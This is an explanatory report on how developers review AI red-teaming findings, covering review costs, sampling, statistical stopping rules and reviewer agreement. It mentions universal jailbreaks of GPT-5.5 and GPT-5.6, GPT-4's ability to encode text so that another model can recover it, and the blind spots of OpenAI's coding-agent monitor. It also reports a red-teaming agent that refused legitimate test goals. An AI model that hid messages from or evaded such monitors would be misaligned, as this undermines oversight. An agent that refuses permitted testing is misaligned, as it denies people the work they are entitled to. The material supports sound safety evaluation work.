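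What experts can learn depends on which version of the model they test. Those who test it before OpenAI adds safeguards can learn what it is capable of, but it may be hard to use and unlike the product people eventually get. With partial safeguards in place, they can test the model's refusals. A version with all its model and system safeguards is closer to the final product, but may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that apply after release. Only the released product has all these protections, and by then the public is using it. A finding from an early version may also be obsolete by launch, so a reviewer needs to know which version it came from.

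OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies topics, threat models and reporting formats for more structured tests. Experts can send attacks in bulk through a programming interface, or use the ordinary product to see what users will encounter. A specialised platform can display several replies to the same prompt side by side, which makes it obvious when an attack works only some of the time.

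OpenAI also turns expert findings into automated tests. For the image generator DALL·E 3, red teamers found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts using theirs as seeds. A classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL·E 3's image requests had refused the prompts that broke the rules or rewritten them sufficiently. In another case, red teamers identified an ability that needed its own test, rather than more prompts for an existing one. They discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then tested whether the model could disguise a text so that another model could recover it.

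Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the process with examples but don't measure how many weaknesses it finds or misses. They acknowledge that the process takes considerable time and money, and that judging a model's output requires more knowledge as models improve.

### Red-teaming inside companies

*Organization Matters* describes a less orderly process. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals, so the interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

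Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which participants called inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. One participant used ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of misinformation into many variants, and the rest of the team adopted the method. Another argued that experts from several fields should supply the first examples and principles for an automated tool. In both approaches, a machine varies seeds that people provide.

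Some employers narrowed the search before it began. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert on a government project worked from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. A search of this kind could easily miss a harmful reply that uses none of the listed words.

Managers also interfered with testers' decisions to pursue a finding. Testers of a weather-forecasting system got into its backend and paused the sensors that supplied its data. One tester said the organisation's leaders were furious and ordered the team to halt the attacks. The researchers attribute this kind of resistance partly to the fact that red-teaming often begins after a product is built, when changes are expensive. They recommend red-teaming throughout development, but they did not test whether that reduces the resistance.

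### Deferring to the machine's ranking

If an automated search sorts its results by score, a reviewer with limited time will probably start at the top. The ranking affects which attempts the reviewer reads, and the scores may also affect how the reviewer judges them. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's suggestions automation bias. For the tutor, ranking strategies by number of successes would put the deliberate mistake well below the teacher's pose.

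The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' experiment with the shopping assistant, in which participants frequently accepted the AI agent's verdicts and draft reports with little change. Accepting a correct verdict is not a mistake, so researchers would need to show that people accept wrong machine verdicts they would have rejected on their own to demonstrate harmful deference. The experiment also compared having an agent with having none, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

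Deference to automated tools may still be a problem despite the distrust reported in *Organization Matters*. The red teamers who expressed that distrust were explaining why they did not rely on the tools. People whose job is to process a machine's output have less freedom to ignore it, and they may trust it more as the tools improve.

To limit reviewers' deference to the machine, a team could shuffle the attempts within each group, hide the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded a rating, and include some low-ranked attempts in every batch. Similarly, Scale AI's graders rate a request before reading the reply. A team could also plant known weaknesses and known false alarms in the list to measure how many the reviewer gets wrong. These measures take little effort, but neither Park and colleagues nor *Organization Matters* tested them. Researchers could test the effect of order directly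 by giving two groups of reviewers the same attempts in different orders and comparing which weaknesses each group missed.

### Recognising only familiar strategies

A reviewer may also read the right transcript but misunderstand it. One who has just dismissed dozens of the tutor's permitted worked examples as false flags could easily dismiss the deliberate mistake too, because the tutor is also allowed to correct mistakes.

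Some interviewees in *Organization Matters* said that familiarity limits what red teamers look for. One said that people who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs related to that training, which makes them less creative and leads them into the defenders' traps. Another recalled a manager who told the team to avoid strategies already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed them. A team that follows this instruction may miss an old strategy that works again.

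Experts in a subject can still miss problems. Psychologists helped one company design a therapy chatbot, and a participant said there was nothing wrong with their assessment questionnaires themselves. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and grew impatient with long ones. Quaye and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that expert testing often finds a narrower range of failures than crowd testing, partly because small groups lack the cultural background to notice some problems.

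Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples in the instructions raise the success rate because they give the attacker a pattern to imitate. If so, examples could also make the search less varied, although the experiment doesn't settle this.

*Organization Matters* proposes involving people from outside the organisation, including vulnerable users and people who might misuse the system. One company in the study had already recruited particularly aggressive users to work alongside its red team. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' assumptions, but they may not know which behaviour the rules permit, so they work best alongside someone who does.

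The researchers also recommend taxonomies, organised lists of risks and attacks that help red teamers compare and combine strategies and notice gaps. They warn that red teamers can end up following a taxonomy like a script, and that defenders who see it in advance can prepare for the listed attacks. They did not test either recommendation in their interviews.

A simpler safeguard is to put successes that fit no known strategy in a separate group and review that group before the large, familiar ones. In the tutor example, this would keep the deliberate mistake from getting lost among the permitted replies, provided the reviewer noticed that it didn't belong there. A team could test whether its reviewers notice such cases by planting a strategy they have never seen and counting how many of them set it apart.

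## How much review is enough

A company can put three kinds of effort into red-teaming before a release: computing time for automated search, expert time for attacking the model, and expert time for reviewing the results. Developers' published figures mostly cover the first two. More of one kind does not make up for a shortage of another. If the company behind the homework tutor doubles its computing time, the reviewer has more flagged attempts to read by the same Friday deadline.

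### Computing time and expert attacks

OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to its report on the model's safety testing, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The unit converts time on different chips into time on one standard chip, the Nvidia A100. One A100 would take about 80 years to do this much work, and 10,000 would take about three days.

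OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed only six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version it was given.

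AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own search had finished by then, so this does not prove that 700,000 GPU hours of searching had missed them. However, AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Real attackers lack this access and would probably have needed longer.

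Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for over a month, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI gives the calendar time but not the number of people or the hours they worked, so the total could be a hundred hours or several thousand.

AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. This is a factor of 42, so both figures may come from the same comparison. The testers still broke every system. The requests and the testers' access may have been different for GPT-5.5, so the six-hour figure for that model does not show that progress has stalled since then.

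Time to the first jailbreak is a reasonable measure of how much effort an attack takes, but a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has, because a team that stops after its first success has found only one.

OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections, which gave testers more time. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) report neither GPU hours nor expert hours, so readers can't tell from these announcements whether the effort grew with the model's capabilities.

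### What three hours of search leaves to read

Dheekonda and colleagues describe a test in which one operator told an AI agent in plain language what to look for, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and had a judge model score the results. The target was Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, across 68 goals.

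The researchers list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial jailbreaks and 253 refusals among the 674 attacks, a success rate of 62% if only full and partial jailbreaks count. Their headline success rate is 85%, based on 573 findings. At least 152 of those findings must therefore be refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings rated low in severity. The company's software creates a "finding" automatically, before anyone has reviewed it, and in this test the same model was both attacker and judge.

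A reviewer who read all 573 findings within the three hours the search took would have had 19 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 96 hours, more than 30 times as long as the search. Even the 232 findings rated critical would take 39 hours. Dheekonda and colleagues say that the operator reviewed results, but they don't say how many, how long the review took or how often the operator overruled the judge.

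The paper claims that its agent reduces weeks of work to hours. This is plausible for writing code and setting up attacks, which the agent did without help. But the researchers timed only the agent, and they acknowledge that they did not formally compare its choice of strategies with that of experts. They also say that a full assessment, with more attacks and more kinds of harm, takes days.

In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. He also says the agent sometimes refused to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. A team that uses such an agent should therefore check which goals it skipped, since these may be the most dangerous. Help Net Security concludes that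 the valuable skill will be triage, or deciding which of several hundred automated findings are real risks.

### The cost of reading

In the retest of the homework tutor, the judge flagged 575 attempts, of which only 80 were real successes. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 96 hours, and about 82 of those hours would go to false flags. A reviewer who can read for 30 hours a week would get through 180 attempts, so the company would need four reviewers to finish in a week, or seven if two people had to read every attempt.

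Ten minutes may be more than enough to review a short exchange with a tutor, but it is far too little for the work of some agents. In OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-5.6, an attacker had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls to complete one task. AISI has introduced an open-source tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work and decide which parts of the record to examine closely.

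A quick first look can reduce review time. If the reviewer spends one minute on each of the 575 attempts, discards 400 obvious refusals, and reads the remaining 175 in full, the total falls from 96 hours to 39. But the reviewer may miss replies that open with a refusal and then comply, like those in Gao's study.

A better judge would save even more time. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of failed attempts instead of 5%, and still caught 80 of the 100 successes, the list would shrink to 179 attempts and take 30 hours to read in full. The company might therefore do better to spend its first few days of expert time improving the judge.

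None of this reading would uncover the 20 successes that the judge missed. A reviewer who read the unflagged attempts at random would take about 78 hours to find each one.

### Choosing what to read

If the company has only 20 hours for review, it can check 120 of the 575 flagged attempts. It could pick them at random, take some from each strategy, or start with the highest-scoring ones.

A random sample is best for estimating the judge's precision. On average, 17 of the 120 attempts would be real successes, and the company could estimate the precision to within about 5.5 percentage points. But if a strategy produced only three of the real successes among the 575 flags, the sample has a 49% chance of missing all three.

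A sample stratified by strategy makes it harder to miss the small groups. The reviewer first sorts the flagged attempts by apparent strategy and then reads some from every group. Suppose there are 12 groups, and the reviewer reads ten attempts from each:

| Group | Flagged attempts | Read | Real successes among those read | Estimated real successes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's pose | 300 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
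| Uploaded worksheets | 150 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Ten small groups of similar size | 125 | 100 | 28 | 35 |
| Total | 575 | 120 | 30 | 80 |

The reviewer has to weight each group by its size. Of the 120 attempts read, 30 (25%) were real successes, but the small groups are heavily overrepresented. After weighting, the estimate is 80 out of 575, or 14%. The estimates for the two large groups are still very rough, because one real success in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The method also depends on the sorting, because the reviewer is unlikely to see an unfamiliar strategy that ends up in the group of 300.

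Reading only the highest-scoring attempts may turn up the most real successes per hour, if the judge's scores are reasonably accurate. But the company learns nothing about the lower-scoring attempts, so it can't use the result to estimate a success rate. Schwinn and colleagues found that an automated search also pushes the judge's mistakes towards the top of the list.

OpenAI has measured what a cutoff like this can miss, although in a different setting. It uses an AI monitor to check its coding agents' work for misbehaviour and rate the severity from 0 to 4. People mainly review the transcripts rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its classifications. On 63 borderline cases, it did so in only 69%.

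OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle kinds of misbehaviour it had not been told about. For each known category, the researchers removed all or nearly all of the description from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases as at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them as 3. People who read only the top two levels would miss more than half of the cases in an unanticipated category. OpenAI says it is developing extra stages that would escalate unusual transcripts with lower ratings for closer review. A red-teaming judge looks for successful attacks rather than misbehaving agents, but it could easily have the same weakness, because its instructions also describe harms that someone anticipated.

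The four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Reading time | What it can estimate | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 575 | 96 hours | Precision, and the frequency of every strategy among the flags | Successes the judge did not flag |
| Random sample of 120 | 20 hours | Precision, to within about 5.5 points | Rare strategies |
| Ten from each of 12 groups | 20 hours, plus sorting | Rough precision for each strategy, and for the whole list after weighting | Strategies sorted into the wrong group |
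| The 120 highest scores | 20 hours | Nothing beyond those 120 | Real successes with low scores, including unfamiliar ones |

A sensible compromise is to spend most of the 20 hours on a stratified sample and the rest on a few high-scoring attempts and some that fit no group. The high-scoring ones are worth reading because a single severe case can matter more than any average, but the reviewer should leave them out of the estimate of precision.

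The reviewer need not fix the number per group in advance. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method for testing language models that stops running each question once its results are precise or stable enough. In a representative test of 200 questions with ten runs each, the method cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents it as a response to tests becoming longer and more expensive while release schedules leave less time for them.

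The method saves computing time; that it could also save reviewers' time is an inference. The reviewer could read five attempts from each group and continue only where the verdicts were mixed. This would work well for estimating precision but badly for finding rare successes. If three of the 300 attempts in the largest group were real successes, the reviewer would find none of them in the first five about 95% of the time, and would stop too early.

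### No successes in 300 attempts

Deciding when to stop is easier if the team can put a number on what it may have missed. Suppose the company repairs the tutor again and makes 300 random attempts, all of which fail. If the true success rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would occur only 5% of the time:

0.99^300 = 0.049

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. A shortcut, often called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts. Even then, if pupils make a million attempts a year, a success rate just under the bound would mean almost 1,000 finished answers.

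The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every success. If the judge catches only 80%, 300 attempts without a flag put the bound at about 1.25%. The attempts must also be independent and a random sample of those the company wants to make a claim about.

An adaptive search breaks both of these conditions. Each attempt builds on earlier ones, so 300 failures may amount to very few separate tests. Suppose the search tried ten strategies 30 times each, and every strategy either always works or never works. The company has then tested ten strategies, not 300 attempts, and the bound is much weaker:

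1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

Even this bound applies only to the kinds of strategy the search tends to propose. Real attackers may try others, and they adapt to the defence they face.

A strong search that fails is better evidence of safety than 300 careless attempts, but nobody can turn it into a percentage in this way. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search of GPT-5.6 had a success rate of 0%. That figure applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI still expected to find others.

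The size of the search also matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit on computing time changes how capable AI agents appear to be. The paper covers capability tests, but an automated attacker is also an AI system with limited computing time. A developer that reports finding no universal jailbreak should therefore state how much computing time it used to search for one.

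### Strategies that appear only once

A team that keeps finding successes needs to know whether further searching will reveal anything new. Suppose a reviewer has confirmed 200 successes and sorted them by strategy, and ten strategies appear exactly once. The chance that the next success will use a new strategy is roughly:

10 / 200 = 5%

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If we set aside one of the 200 successes at random, there is a ten in 200 chance that none of the other 199 used the same strategy, in which case it would have looked new. The next success should have about the same chance of using a new strategy.

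The team can convert this estimate into hours of review. At 5%, it should expect to confirm about 20 more successes before seeing a new strategy. If only 14% of flagged attempts are real successes, as in the tutor's retest, an expert would have to read about 144 of them, which takes 24 hours, or three working days. The team can then decide whether one more strategy is worth that time. It can't learn from the estimate whether the new strategy would be trivial or dangerous.

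The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer divides strategies. A reviewer who counts posing as a teacher and posing as a head teacher as separate strategies will have more strategies that appear only once, and so a higher estimate, than one who groups them together.

An adaptive search can make the estimate fall even though the team has learned nothing. Suppose the search settles on the teacher's pose after the first 200 successes and produces 800 more with it. The ten single cases are still single, so the estimate drops to 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The estimate is right that this search will probably not find anything new soon, but that is because the search no longer tries other attacks. The tutor may have as many undiscovered weaknesses as before.

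A team could partly avoid this by starting many separate searches from scratch and counting only the first success from each, so that the successes aren't copies of one another. But searches that use the same attacking model will favour the same kinds of attack, so even a low estimate from separate runs doesn't show what a different attacker would find.

### When two reviewers find the same weaknesses

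Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the total number of weaknesses, which a team needs to calculate its coverage. Suppose one finds 30 weaknesses, a colleague finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The colleague found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 weaknesses, or 40%. If the colleague found the same share of all weaknesses, then the colleague's 24 finds are 40% of a total of 60. Together the two found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 weaknesses, or 70% of that total, which leaves 18 unfound. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

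The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. Nine weaknesses in common would imply 80 in total, with 35 not yet found, while 15 in common would imply 48 in total, with nine not yet found. The reviewers therefore have to decide carefully whether two differently worded reports describe the same weakness.

The method also assumes that finding a weakness once does not make it more likely that the other reviewer will find it. Reviewers with the same training break this assumption, because they tend to notice the same things. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, of which 20 are familiar and 80 are unfamiliar. Each reviewer finds 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Each will find about 26, with about 17 in common, and the formula gives:

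26 × 26 / 17 ≈ 40

The reviewers would conclude that they had found 35 of 40 weaknesses, when there are actually 100. Their agreement would mostly reflect their shared training, so it would be less reassuring than it looks. If both read results from the same automated search, their estimate also leaves out every weakness the search missed.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one reviewer concentrates on algebra and the other on essays, they will find few of the same weaknesses. With three weaknesses in common instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 60 to 240.

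OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is to keep testers independent. The company says it has long-standing relationships with the organisations it uses, whose testers learn its risk categories and refine their techniques from one launch to the next. This saves time but probably also makes the teams more alike. A large overlap in the jailbreaks they found would therefore be weak evidence of good coverage, and a team that had never worked with OpenAI would be a useful check. In its account of the testing, OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks each team found or how many they had in common.

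### Reading speed and fatigue

These calculations assume the reviewer is as accurate on the 575th attempt as on the first. Dheekonda and colleagues report no experiment that varied how long experts spent on each attempt or how long they had been working, and neither does OpenAI in the two system cards. The discussion of speed and fatigue below is therefore inference, and the error rates are invented.

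Reviewers may find more real successes by reading faster, even if they make more mistakes. In 20 hours, a reviewer can read 120 flagged attempts at ten minutes each or 240 at five minutes each. Suppose 14% of flagged attempts are real successes, and the reviewer recognises 95% of these at the slower pace and 70% at the faster one. The reviewer would then find about 16 successes at the slower pace and about 24 at the faster one. The reviewer would find fewer at the faster pace only if recognition fell below 47.5%, half the slower rate. This might happen with long agent transcripts or with strategies that depend on a small detail early in a conversation. A faster reader may also accept more false flags, which the engineers would then have to investigate.

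Fatigue is likely to matter more when most flags are false. In the tutor's retest, a reviewer rejects about six attempts for every one accepted, and could fall into the habit of rejecting. Suppose the 80 real successes are spread evenly through the list, and the reviewer misses 5% of those in the first half and 25% of those in the second. The reviewer would miss 12 in all, ten of them in the second half. If the list runs from the highest score to the lowest, those ten would be among the lower-scoring successes, which may include the least familiar strategies.

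Fatigue can also make the two-reviewer estimate of the total too low. If both reviewers read the list in the same order and tire towards the end, they will miss many of the same weaknesses. Giving each reviewer a different random order avoids this without adding work.

A developer could measure these effects using attempts whose correct verdicts it already knows, perhaps from an earlier release. It could randomly assign reviewers to spend two, five or ten minutes on each attempt. It would need to spread the real successes evenly through the working day, then compare how many the reviewers caught at each speed, in each hour and for each strategy.

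## When expert reviewers disagree

A developer can count a reviewer's mistakes only on attempts whose correct verdict it already knows. For new attempts, the usual check is a second reviewer, and the two will sometimes disagree. Suppose two teachers read the same replies from the homework tutor and reach different verdicts on one in five. The release team can't tell from that figure alone whether a teacher was careless, the company's rule was vague, or the two have different ideas about what a tutor should do.

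### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a reviewer's mistake, such as a teacher skimming a long reply and missing the finished answer in its last line. Gao's annotators made this kind of mistake when a reply opened with a refusal and then complied.

Two careful reviewers can disagree because a rule is unclear. For example, if a grading rule doesn't specify whether a solution without its last line counts as an answer, each teacher has to guess. Wan and colleagues found that automated judges can differ for the same reason.

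Reviewers also differ in what they know. A mathematics teacher may think the tutor gave only a hint on a chemistry problem, while a chemist sees that the hint leaves the pupil nothing to work out. Reviewers who lack the relevant knowledge may judge by the wording instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings differed by 100 points between prompts that asked for the same dangerous content in different words. Agreement doesn't show that reviewers have the expertise, because two who lack it can make the same mistake.

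Finally, reviewers can agree on the facts and the rule but disagree about the harm. Both teachers accept that the tutor gave away an answer after a deliberate mistake. One thinks this is trivial because the pupil sees a correct method. The other thinks it is serious because the class teacher can no longer tell who needs help.

A team can usually find the cause by asking both reviewers for their reasons:

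| Cause | What the reasons reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One reviewer changes the verdict on rereading | Practice, shorter sessions and a second reading |
| Unclear rule | Both cite the same rule but read it differently | Rewrite the rule and review the affected attempts again |
| Different expertise | One knows a relevant fact that the other doesn't | Send the attempt to someone who knows the subject |
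| Different views of harm | Both accept the facts and the rule but weigh the consequences differently | Keep both ratings and the reasons |

Training reduces slips and helps reviewers apply a clear rule, but it won't give a mathematics teacher a chemist's expertise. It can also hide disagreement about how serious a harm is. If a trainer tells everyone to rate deliberate mistakes as trivial, agreement will rise, but the release team won't learn that some reviewers objected.

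### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. Two reviewers who each reject 93% of attempts at random will agree about 87% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each reviewer had kept the same proportion of "yes" verdicts but assigned them at random:

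kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 flagged attempts. Both accept 20 as real and both reject 60. They split on the other 20, with each reviewer accepting ten that the other rejects. Raw agreement is 80%. Each reviewer has accepted 30 and rejected 70, so the expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, and kappa is:

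(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Now suppose real findings are rarer. Both reviewers accept 2, both reject 88, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. Raw agreement rises to 90%. But each reviewer has accepted only 7 and rejected 93, so the agreement expected by chance is 87%, and kappa falls to 0.23.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that one reviewer's "yes" has the other's support |
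|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common findings | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Rare findings | 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 | 29% |

The last column shows why the figure falls. When findings are rare, almost all of the agreement is about attempts that both reviewers rejected. The reviewers mostly disagree about the attempts that at least one of them accepted, which are the ones the release team cares about most. Reporting only the 90% agreement would hide this disagreement.

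Kappa can be lower because real findings are rare, even when the reviewers are just as accurate. Take two reviewers who each catch 80% of real findings and wrongly accept 10% of false ones, and whose errors are independent. If half the findings they review are real, they will agree on 75% of them and have a kappa of 0.49. If one in 100 is real, they will agree on 82% and have a kappa of 0.05. A developer should therefore publish the counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and splits, so that readers can judge how rare real findings were.

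Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 0.53 and 0.24 for the two cases above, almost the same as kappa. It can also handle more than two reviewers, missing ratings, and scales on which a gap between 1 and 5 should count for more than a gap between 1 and 2. By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good, and researchers should not rely on data with an alpha below 0.67. An alpha below zero means reviewers disagree more than they would by chance.

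### Agreement on harmful replies

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), a study from the data company Appen, measured how closely annotators agreed on the harmfulness of model replies. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image, and the researchers sent each prompt to four models. Seventeen trained annotators then rated the 2,904 replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

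Reviewers most often disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless attempt to engage with the request. This accounted for more than half of the disagreements about Claude's replies. The distinction matters when studying how often a model refuses, but the reply is harmless either way. For Pixtral 12B, a small model from the French company Mistral, reviewers also disagreed notably at the severe end of the scale. Whether a reply is rated "very" or "extremely" harmful could affect which weakness engineers fix first.

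The researchers later gave the same prompts to newer versions of the models and reported the results in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026). Across all eight models, annotators disagreed most often over whether a reply was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". This disagreement matters more because it can decide whether an attack counts as a success. Annotators almost never rated the same reply at opposite ends of the scale.

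The follow-up also reports exact agreement and a third statistic, Gwet's AC2, which is meant to cope better with lopsided ratings. The three measures can give very different impressions:

| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Ratings of "very" or "extremely" harmful | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 9% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 4% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
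| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 3% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Annotators gave identical ratings less often for Pixtral's replies than for Claude's, yet alpha, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is much higher for Pixtral. Harmful replies were common for Pixtral, so chance agreement was low, which raised its alpha.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences in alpha. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the lowest rating equally often, but their alphas are far apart. GPT-4o's harmful replies were more often severe, and severe harm is probably easier to recognise. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's other ratings were "mildly harmful", the category next to the most disputed boundary.

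Even the same ratings can produce different alphas. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, Ford and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.53 in 2025 and 0.28 in the follow-up, although the two papers list identical totals for every rating. They don't explain the change, but it probably comes from how they calculated alpha, such as whether they counted refusals as a separate level. Alphas from different studies are hard to compare unless both calculation methods are reported.

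### What earlier red-teaming studies found

Agreement was lower in Anthropic's 2022 project. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and rated from 0 to 4 how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating.

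Part of the disagreement was therefore about degree, and part came from including a person with a stake in the result. The instructions probably contributed too, because the researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also doubted that the crowd workers knew enough to judge some replies, such as those about weapons or drug chemistry. One remedy they suggested was to let workers mark attacks that need an expert. This option would take little work to add to any review form, and it would show which replies reviewers thought were harmless and which they couldn't judge.

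In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind tried to match reviewers to the subject. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations in which people attacked a language model. Medical professionals judged replies on medical topics, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers mostly used annotators from the targeted group, because they considered lived experience a form of expertise too.

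Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the paper gives 39% in its table but 30% in its text. When the researchers analysed the two rules separately, only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when the model left a user's offensive remark unchallenged. There was no independent standard for who was right, so the comparison shows that the groups noticed different things but not which was more accurate.

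Even with this matching, alpha was only 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no judgements. The annotators' written reasons showed that some of the disagreement came from the instructions. They disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it. A clearer policy could settle both questions.

When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. According to Weidinger and colleagues, these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. The researchers kept all three ratings to preserve a record of the original disagreement.

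However, the two-step threshold misses some disagreements. On a four-point scale with two ratings on each side, the two middle ratings are only one step apart but mean opposite yes-or-no verdicts. A team that has to decide whether a finding is real should send those cases to a third reader as well.

### Do experts agree more?

Subject experts can disagree as much as crowd workers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, they worked separately and rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and correctness.

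The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. With all the ratings pooled, it was 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or from error.

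The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 96% of those that Expert A scored 4. Interviews showed that Expert C wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Alpha on this quality was −0.20, but the intraclass correlation was slightly positive, so the negative alpha probably reflects the experts' different standards more than any tendency to rank replies in opposite orders.

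Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. That is only partly convincing. If the scoring guide had said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the two experts would probably have given similar scores, though they would still have disagreed about whether the guide was right.

In its account of the experts' philosophies, the paper describes Expert C as consistently strict and as seeing the most potential harm, but it defines the harm scale in two conflicting ways. It says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. If 5 is best, Expert C saw the least harm.

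Experts also tended to disagree more when the stakes were higher. The average deviation between ratings was 0.60 points for replies about suicide and 0.46 for those about attention disorders. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, although in the paper's table the figure is very slightly higher for replies that reinforce hallucinations. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but they don't suggest that experts agree more about the worst cases.

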